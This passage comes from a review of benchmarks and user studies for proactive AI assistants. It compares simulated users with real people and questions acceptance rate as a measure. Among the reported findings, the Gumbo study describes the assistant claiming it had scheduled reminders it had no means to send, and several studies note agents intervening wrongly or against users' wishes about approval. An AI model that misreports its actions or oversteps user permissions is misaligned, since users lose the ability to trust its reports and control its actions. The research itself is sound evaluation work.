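Seed 2.0 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B scored exactly that, and Claude scored only six points more. Qwen3.5-9B completed only 5% of the personalized tasks, so its 66% may come mostly from staying silent. The separate rates for silence and action are more informative than the total. Qwen3.5-397B correctly stayed silent in 73.7% of the cases that called for silence, but acted in only 31.8% of the cases that called for action. An idle agent would score zero on the action cases.

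The mix of tasks also affects the error analysis. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents are more likely to do too much than too little, because Claude stepped in wrongly about 12 times and was wrongly passive only 4 times. But it had 40 chances to make the first error and 24 to make the second. Claude did still tend to do too much, but the error rates, 30% and 17%, differ by less than the raw counts.

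### PARE and its app screens

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (PARE), by Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses a more active simulated user than KnowU-Bench, whose simulator speaks only when the agent asks it something. PARE's simulator also uses the phone, and the agent watches what it does.

PARE models each of nine apps as a finite state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them, and has no screenshots. The email app's three states are the mailbox, an open message and a draft. From the mailbox, the user can open a message or start a draft, but she can't send anything until she is in the draft and has filled in the recipient. The agent can send the same email from anywhere with a single function call. A notification shows the user only the beginning of a new message, while the agent gets the full text.

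The user moves first in each turn. The agent then looks things up and either waits or proposes a task. It can't change anything until the user accepts, and after a refusal it goes back to watching. In one example, an email arrives setting a monthly budget for an apartment search. The agent checks the user's saved apartments, lists those over budget and offers to remove them.

The benchmark built on this system, PARE-Bench, has 143 such tasks. A language model wrote them, and the researchers checked each one. They report three main measures:

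Proposal rate = turns with a proposal / all turns

Acceptance rate = accepted proposals / all proposals

Success rate = goals achieved / all goals

A goal counts as achieved if the phone ends up in the right state, whether the user or the agent did the work. Each agent attempted every task four times.

| Model | Proposal rate | Acceptance rate | Success rate | Succeeded all four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
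| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% | 16.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.5% | 71.2% | 35.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.5% | 63.7% | 18.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.0% | 58.4% | 10.0% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% |

Claude and Gemini 3 Flash tied for the highest success rate, but Gemini 3 Flash interrupted 1.5 times as often. The simulated user accepted nearly as many of Qwen 3 4B's proposals as of Gemini 3 Flash's, but Qwen finished far fewer tasks, so its main problem seems to be carrying out the work. A test using a recording couldn't have shown this, because it would have ended with the proposal. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

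The simulated user sometimes neither accepts nor refuses a proposal. She refused 7.8% of Claude's proposals straight away. After another 17.8%, she ignored the proposal and looked at the email or calendar entry herself, and in about two-thirds of these cases the test reached its ten-turn limit before she decided. With Gemma, she ignored the proposal and looked for herself 74.7% of the time. Nathani and colleagues take a high share of such cases as a sign that the agent made its proposals too soon. That seems reasonable, since a user can hardly agree to a plan in a message she hasn't opened.

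PARE requires the agent to ask before every task, so the test can't show whether the agent would otherwise act without permission or continue after a refusal. Every task also has a goal, so an agent gets no credit for recognizing that the user needs nothing.

### Needs hidden across several sessions

KnowU-Bench and PARE treat each task separately, but an assistant can also learn from what a user told it weeks ago. *π-Bench* (2026) tests this with office work instead of phone tasks. Five simulated professionals, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, each have 20 sessions with the agent. A session usually opens with a short request that leaves out some of what the user wants, such as a file-naming rule they set in an earlier session.

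The 100 tasks contain 524 of these hidden intents. An intent counts as "completed" if the agent satisfies it without being told, "inferred" if the agent asks the right question, and "provided" if the user has to bring it up. The proactivity score is the share of intents in the first two groups. A separate completeness score measures whether the finished work meets a checklist.

Kimi K2.5 scored 61.6% for completeness but 43.1% for proactivity, so it did decent work once the user had explained everything. When the researchers deleted the earlier sessions that a task depended on, three models' proactivity scores fell by 9.5 points on average and their completeness scores by 2.5. The agents evidently used the history to anticipate needs, and the user's later explanations made up for most of the loss in completeness.

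GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity score on π-Bench, 67.0%, but it also simulated the user and did part of the grading. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 was only 1.5 points, which would mean little even with a neutral grader. Experts disagreed with less than 4% of the grading decisions they checked. The simulated user never turns down help, and most of the work starts from a request, so the benchmark provides little evidence about unsolicited offers.

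### When a different model plays the user

All these scores depend on the assumption that a language model accepts and refuses roughly as a person would. If it did, replacing the model with another good one shouldn't change the results much. Nathani and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks. Each cell gives the acceptance rate followed by the success rate.

| Agent | GPT-5-mini as user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as user | Qwen 3 4B as user |
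|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 79.8% / 45.5% | 49.5% / 26.0% | 80.0% / 36.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% / 37.0% | 34.7% / 25.0% | 77.0% / 36.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% / 35.0% | 32.9% / 26.0% | 74.6% / 44.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 61.6% / 20.0% | 23.9% / 13.5% | 76.4% / 11.5% |

Simulated users accept the same agents' suggestions about twice as often when GPT-5-mini plays the user as when Claude does. The order of the agents also partly changes, although Nathani and colleagues say it stays the same. Claude has the highest acceptance rate of the agents with all three simulated users, and the small Qwen model always has the lowest success rate, but the agent with the highest success rate varies. Claude leads by 8.5 points with GPT-5-mini as the user, three agents are practically tied with Claude as the user, and Gemini 3 Flash leads by 8 points with Qwen as the user.

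A lenient user also makes it harder to tell agents apart. Suppose the user would want a share w of an agent's offers, and the simulator accepts a fraction a of the wanted offers and b of the unwanted ones. Then

Acceptance rate = w × a + (1 − w) × b

Suppose users want 80% of one agent's offers and 40% of another's. A careful simulator that accepts 90% of wanted offers and 10% of unwanted ones would give the agents acceptance rates of 74% and 42%. A lenient simulator that accepts 95% of wanted offers and 75% of unwanted ones would give them 91% and 83%. Such leniency may be why the four agents' acceptance rates are within six points of each other when Qwen simulates the user, compared with 18 points for GPT-5-mini and 26 for Claude.

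The acceptance rate also depends on the wording of the prompt. PARE tells its simulated user to be "EXTREMELY STRICT" about accepting proposals and to reject any she is unsure about. The researchers chose that instruction, and nothing in the benchmark shows that real phone users are equally strict.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in customer service. The same shop agent, built on GPT-4o, completed 67.0% of its tasks when one model played the customer and 75.9% when another did. On a smaller set of tasks with people as customers, the agent completed 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated customers were a less accurate guide to the second group, with an average error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the first. This is a reason for caution about the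 simulated grandmother in KnowU-Bench, since the same model plays both her and the student.

### Do simulated users refuse as people do?

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct comparison of simulated users with real people. In it, 451 people and 31 simulators played airline and shop customers in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators were more polite, volunteered more details and reacted more mildly when something went wrong. Very short messages made up 29% of what people wrote, but only 1% of what GPT-4o wrote as a simulated customer.

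The researchers combined measures of behavior, task outcomes and ratings into an index of how closely a simulator resembles real users. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. GPT-4o, which simulates the user in KnowU-Bench, scored 71.2, and GPT-5-mini, which does so in PARE, scored 71.5.

The people in this study were also role-playing and had been told what to want, so the results can't show how someone reacts to an unrequested offer. Liang Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, avoids this problem by using 2,790 real conversations between an AI salesperson and parents looking for matches for their adult children. Payment records show that 793 of the conversations ended in a purchase.

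At several points in 374 of these conversations, a simulator read the real exchange so far and wrote the parent's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages. Among parents who never bought anything, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The parent was considering a purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. For example, where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked about the price. The simulated messages were much closer to the real ones for parents who did buy.

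Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient corrected its average level of resistance, but it also resisted more when playing buyers, which made its portrayal of them too negative. With Ana's cards, such a simulator might refuse the right number of offers but not the ones she would refuse. This evidence comes from one Chinese matchmaking service, and declining a sales pitch isn't the same as dismissing a card. Still, it is the most relevant evidence here because these customers were free to walk away.

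PARE's simulated user has less freedom. Nathani and colleagues give the example of a user instructed to schedule a meeting with Alice. The user can refuse a proposal that is vague or based on a misunderstanding, but can hardly decide against meeting Alice. KnowU-Bench has a similar limit, since the profile already determines the user's routines. That makes GPT-4o's answers more consistent, but it leaves out cases such as a Friday when Ana doesn't want her usual noodles.

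Even with such information, simulators don't always refuse when they should. In *CustomerSim* (2026), simulated shoppers accepted products that didn't meet the conditions they had stated, then justified the choice. Training aimed at this problem made them reject such products more consistently.

Simulated users can also push back more often than real users do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

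The simulator also objected for different reasons than real users did. After a challenge, it objected 49% of the time if another model had judged the assistant wrong and 21% if that model had judged it right, compared with 24% and 19% for real users. Sometimes the simulator even argued against the opinion it was supposed to hold. In 21.2% of its replies to challenges, it said the assistant had misread its request, compared with 5.7% for real users. Two Claude models responded to disagreement more like real users, but they pushed back far too often.

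A simulator with this tendency would be good at catching a card with the wrong restaurant or hour. It would be worse at simulating Ana when the details are right but she doesn't want the agent involved. Language models produced most of these labels, and Huang studied replies in a chat, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to phone assistants.

### The designers' case for simulators

Most designers of these benchmarks concede that their simulated users aren't realistic. Nathani and colleagues note that theirs don't get tired or do several things at once, and that real people differ in how far they trust an assistant. In defense of simulation, the π-Bench researchers argue that long tests with live users are expensive, hard to repeat and hard to scale up. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) also cites privacy as a reason to simulate users, but acknowledges that simulated behavior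 depends on the model, the persona and the prompt.

These are good reasons to use simulators, but they don't show that the simulators are accurate. Some designers have checked this. For *ProPerSim* (2025), ten graduate students rated simulated daily routines at 8.25 out of 10 for naturalness and 8.02 for how well they fitted the persona. But a simulator that produces natural routines may still not refuse suggestions as a real user would. Liang Chen's simulator produced plausible messages for parents who in reality had lost interest.

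More realistic prompts may not be enough to make simulated users behave like real ones. Zhou and colleagues rewrote a GPT-5-mini prompt to correct the differences they had found, and its likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a small trial. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that assistants looked considerably worse when tested with simulators trained on real conversations, which could mean that the usual simulators make the tests too easy. But when Zhou and colleagues tested one such model, it scored only 62.0 for likeness, and they attributed the lower success rates to its difficulty in following instructions.

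Other designers leave the simulated user less to decide. The simulated user in *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) accepts a recommendation if it meets every condition stated in the task and otherwise expresses dissatisfaction without saying why. In Proactivity-Gym, a simulation that runs over several days, Oh and colleagues give each scenario three possible users who differ in how far they want the agent to go on each task. Written conditions and preferences give the simulated user a definite reason to refuse, but they are the designers' guess at what people want.

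As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the agents rank in the same order. For PARE, even a few dozen tasks might show whether real users are closer to the strict Claude simulator or the lenient Qwen one.

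## Whether real people accept the suggestions

*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to score agents by whether people would accept their suggestions. Its benchmark, ProactiveBench, replaces the user with a model trained on human judgments, so its scores depend on how accurately that model predicts what people would accept.

### How ProactiveBench predicts acceptance

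The researchers recorded computer activity with software that logs keystrokes, mouse actions, web pages and programming tools. A language model turned the logs into short descriptions of events, such as a user opening a new browser tab and going to Google. The test set has 233 of these real events. GPT-4o generated the 6,790 training events, using the recordings as examples.

To collect the human verdicts, the researchers had nine language models each propose a task for the same event and kept the five most similar proposals. Three computer science students then accepted or rejected each proposal, or rejected all five if the user seemed to need nothing, and the majority vote became the verdict. Keeping the most similar proposals probably helped the students agree, but it favors common suggestions, as ProactiveMobile's method does.

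Lu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,640 of these cases to predict the verdicts. A model trained to imitate human approval is called a reward model. On 120 other cases, it matched the annotators' majority verdict 91.7% of the time, with an F1 score of 91.8%. GPT-4o, which had no such training, matched it only 50.8% of the time. In the 30 cases where an agent had made a suggestion and the annotators thought the user needed nothing, GPT-4o accepted every suggestion.

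The 120 cases fall into four groups of 30: wanted suggestions, unwanted suggestions, correct silences and missed needs. None of the groups covers a wrong suggestion to someone who wants help, such as offering Ana a table for four when she needs one for two. The 91.7% therefore gives little indication of whether the reward model can catch such mistakes.

### What an F1 of 66.47% means

The best model in the study, a version of Qwen2-7B trained on ProactiveBench, had an F1 of 66.47%. It's easy to read this as the share of suggestions that people accepted. In fact, the reward model accepted 49.78% of them, and the F1 is higher because the agent never missed a need:

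F1 = 2 × 0.4978 × 1 / (0.4978 + 1) = 0.665

The agent never missed a need because it hardly ever kept quiet. With no missed needs, every error was a rejected suggestion, so the share of events at which it made a suggestion is

(1 − accuracy) / (1 − precision) = 0.4934 / 0.5022 ≈ 98%

Training raised the model's precision from 44.0% to 49.8%, but didn't teach it when to hold back a suggestion. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their ranking is now mostly of historical interest.

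Lu and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini propose up to three tasks at once and counted a success if the reward model accepted any of them. GPT-4o-mini's F1 rose from 52% to 79%, but a real user would have to read all the suggestions.

No user accepted or refused a suggestion in this test. The 66.47% figure comes from a model's predictions of what three students would think someone else wanted. HALO's annotators also judged help meant for another person, but they judged every response themselves.

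### Five days with an assistant that watches the screen

In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) let people judge suggestions about their own work. Their assistant, Gumbo, takes screenshots continually and turns them into statements about the user, each with a confidence score. For example, after one of the researchers received a wedding invitation, Gumbo found a place to rent a suit within the researcher's budget.

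Five people ran Gumbo on their computers for five days. It only watched on the first day and made suggestions on the other four. The participants rated 25% of the suggestions 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, and two of the five asked to keep using Gumbo afterwards. They labeled 20.7% of the suggestions as on the right track but failing in execution. In one case, Gumbo reported that it had scheduled reminders for a basketball game, although it had no way to send any. Other poor suggestions came when the user was finishing the task or had already finished it.

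Some of the most popular suggestions were for things the users hadn't thought of. One participant had been reading about a theoretical framework, and Gumbo outlined how it might fit into the participant's research. A forecasting test would probably have counted that outline as an error, because the participant hadn't thought of making one.

The participants also judged 79% of a sample of Gumbo's statements about them to be accurate. The two percentages aren't on the same scale, and 6 is a high rating to require, but the results suggest that an assistant can know a lot about someone without making many suggestions the person values.

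Five people are too few to give a reliable acceptance rate, and these five weren't typical users. All of them knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance, and one said they could install Gumbo only because they trusted the researcher.

### Trust and attention in Proactivity-Gym

Oh and colleagues built Proactivity-Gym to test how help affects a user's later work. In each of its ten scenarios, the agent and the user share limited resources, such as computing time, over 7 to 10 simulated days. One score measures how often the agent puts urgent work first and postpones work that would compete with it. Claude Opus 5 scored 51.7%, and the other eight models scored below 20%.

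To find out whether people care about this, Oh and colleagues asked the 30 students and professionals from their trust study to judge ten other written scenarios. In three of them, an assistant could either help immediately, at the expense of what the user was doing, or work while the user slept. Participants would have accepted the immediate help, which was correct, in 26.7% of cases and the overnight help in 97.8%, even though the overnight work contained mistakes they would have to fix in the morning.

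That comparison was unfair to the immediate help, which could harm the user. In one scenario, it used up most of the AI allowance that the user needed to finish a job application before a deadline. A fairer version removed the conflict and required only a ten-minute review. Participants still preferred the overnight help in 64.4% of cases, which is better evidence that they wanted to protect their attention.

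Participants also cared more about permission than about small omissions. When the user had asked to approve every action, 68.3% of choices went to an assistant that asked first but left something out, over one that did everything correctly without asking. When the user had told the assistant to go ahead, only 15.0% of choices went to an assistant that did so but left something out, and the rest went to one that asked needlessly but got every detail right. In the trust study's week-long logs, an assistant lost an average of 1.86 points on the five-point scale when it went against the user's wishes, and regained 1.27 when it respected them again.

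As with the trust ratings, the participants were only imagining themselves as the user, and nobody interrupted their actual work.

### Unprompted help for programmers

Code editors can log every response to a suggestion, so studies of programmers give more detailed evidence of live reactions. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025), 18 programmers completed three tasks each. One version of the assistant answered only when asked. Another also sent messages and edited code unprompted, and a third did the same and showed its cursor in the editor.

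The two proactive versions stepped in 398 times, roughly once every minute and a half. The programmers engaged with 53.3% of these interventions, for example by replying or using the code. They ignored or didn't notice 34.7%, and the researchers counted the other 12.1% as disruptions. On a seven-point scale, the programmers rated disruption at 1.56 for the version that waited to be asked, 4.61 for the proactive version without a cursor and 3.78 for the one with a cursor. The last two ratings are too close to show that the cursor helped.

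The programmers' reactions depended on what had triggered the help. They engaged with 66.7% of interventions that came after they ran a program, but ignored about half of those that came when they finished a block of code. Many of these only acknowledged the code and offered more help. Inactivity was a poor cue because people who had stopped typing were often thinking hard. Lumière's designers had tried to allow for the same ambiguity.

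Despite the engagement, completion times didn't differ significantly between the three versions. With only 18 participants, the study could have missed a modest reduction.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, ran a larger experiment with 65 students. Each student spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions, all built on GPT-4o. One of the three, the preview version, could also show how a suggestion would change the student's code.

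| Proactive version | Minimum wait | Suggestions at a time | Increase in test cases passed | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20 seconds | 3 | 18.0% | 90% |
| With preview | 20 seconds | 3 | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 5 seconds | 5 | 11.6% | 47% |

The persistent assistant helped students pass about as many additional test cases as the one with the preview, but far fewer students liked it, and many called it distracting or annoying. Measuring only productivity would not have revealed this difference in preference.

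Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to proactivity, but the proactive assistants could also see the student's code, while the ordinary one couldn't. Some of the improvement may have come from this extra information, which an assistant that only answers questions could use too.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 professional developers during their ordinary work rather than in a laboratory. For five days, they used an assistant that offered to improve their code. It made 229 offers, about three per developer per day. The developers engaged with 52% of the offers that came just after they had committed their changes (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history). They dismissed 62% of the offers that came after they had declined an AI edit.

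The researchers conclude that timing matters, and the developers' comments support this. But someone who has just declined an AI edit may also be dissatisfied with the AI, so timing may not explain the whole difference. Developers had to engage with a short notice before the assistant showed them the proposed improvements, so the 52% isn't an acceptance rate for the suggestions themselves.

### Missing figures for Magic Cue

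Google could measure acceptance on a much larger scale, but it doesn't appear to have published how often people see, tap or dismiss Magic Cue's suggestions. Google's *Get personal suggestions on your Pixel with Magic Cue* explains where they appear, including in chats, calls and searches, but gives no usage figures.

Reviews of Magic Cue suggest that the first problem was getting any suggestions at all. Android Authority's reviewer saw it activate during a phone call once in a month. During that call, to the airline Delta, it showed a flight the reviewer had already taken instead of the upcoming one. Suggestions in text messages appeared more often but were "very hit-or-miss". In 9to5Google's *Three months later, have you actually been using Pixel 10’s Magic Cue*, the writer had barely noticed the feature for a couple of months, and one reader had never seen it.

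These are a few people's impressions, and Google has since updated the feature. But an acceptance rate would hide the kind of failure they describe. If Magic Cue showed Ana only one card a month and she tapped every one, her acceptance rate would be 100%. Schenck and AssembleDebug report that both Magic Cue and its successor, Proactive Assistance, fell short of Android Authority's expectations, but they give no usage figures either.

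### Why acceptance is an imperfect measure

The acceptance rate depends on what researchers count as accepting. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines 395 moments in real chatbot conversations when the chatbot proposed how to proceed. Users explicitly agreed to 7.3% of the proposals and to another 2.0% with limits. In 41.3% of cases, they carried on with the proposed activity without explicitly agreeing, and in 24.3% they neither acknowledged the proposal nor built on it. The acceptance rate is about 9% if only explicit agreement counts, and about 51% if carrying on counts too.

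Button clicks don't necessarily show whether people accept suggestions. In the study by Chen and colleagues, students clicked "accept" 69 times and "delete" 6 times, an acceptance rate of 92%. But "accept" only added a suggestion to the chat so that the student could ask about it. Most students who used a suggestion copied or previewed its code without clicking either button, and those who weren't interested could leave a suggestion closed.

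An agent can also get a high acceptance rate by sticking to easy offers. Suppose one agent makes Ana ten small offers a day, such as copying a code from a text message. She accepts nine, and each saves her five seconds. Another agent makes ten bigger offers a day, such as booking a table. She accepts four, and each saves her a minute. If every unwanted offer wastes five seconds of her time, the first agent saves her 40 seconds a day and the second saves her 210, even though the first has an acceptance rate of 90% and the second only 40%.

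Making a suggestion easier to use has a similar effect. Students with the preview button used it more than twice as often as they copied code by hand, but they gained no more in test cases passed than with the standard version.

A refusal or a lack of response is just as ambiguous. Ana may want the table but ignore the card because she is crossing a road. Or she may read the card and book the table herself that evening. The log would show an ignored suggestion, even though the card had reminded her. Chen and colleagues make the same point about programmers, who can benefit indirectly from suggestions they don't accept. PARE's simulated user can delay answering an offer while it reads the message behind it, but a phone's log may not show why a real user did nothing.

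People can also tire of suggestions they would welcome in smaller numbers. Students with the persistent assistant opened 9.5 suggestions per task and copied code 2.1 times, while those with the standard assistant opened 6.4 and copied code 3.1 times. These differences weren't statistically significant, but they fit the students' complaints. A 20-minute session can't show whether people would still read the cards after three months. Novelty may help at first, since 90% of the 20 participants in *ProAgent* (2025), a study of an assistant that uses sensor data, had never used a proactive assistant.

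A suggestion can also change what the user wants. Lumière's users began experimenting with features that the experts had suggested by mistake. In the study by Pu and colleagues, half of the programmers came to rely on the assistant to write code and acted more as reviewers. One said they had shifted from asking how to solve the problem to asking which words would get the agent to solve it. Such a person may accept more suggestions over time even if the suggestions don't improve.

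Steering can also be welcome. Gumbo wrote an outline linking a podcast to one participant's research. The participant called the connections "total garbage", but finally listened to the podcast after having it on a to-do list for ages, and then worked on it for hours. A single yes or no couldn't show that the suggestion was useful as a reminder even though the outline was bad.

### Do benchmark scores predict live acceptance?

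No published study appears to have tested the same group of assistants both on a benchmark and with live users to see whether the rankings match, though several come close.

Lu and colleagues compared their reward model with the judgments of annotators reading logs. In *ProAgent*, 20 participants rated the help several systems offered for situations recorded from the participants' own lives. They knew what they had been doing, which makes them better judges than strangers, but they were no longer doing it when they saw the suggestions. Shaikh and colleagues measured both the accuracy of Gumbo's statements about its users and the value of its suggestions during real work. Because they studied only one assistant, they couldn't test whether a more accurate one would be more useful.

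The trust ratings in Proactivity-Gym are the most direct reason for caution about automatic scores, because the language-model judges seemed more lenient than people when an agent ignored the user's preferred level of intervention. But the two groups rated different cases: the judges rated the agents' runs in the simulation, and the people rated prepared logs.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests how a benchmark could misrank assistants. The standard and persistent assistants used the same language model, and both helped students pass more test cases. They differed mainly in how often they made suggestions and how many they showed, though the persistent one also lacked some guiding instructions. A benchmark that scored each suggestion separately might rate the two about equally, but 90% of students who used the standard assistant preferred it to ordinary chat, compared with 47%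 for the persistent one.
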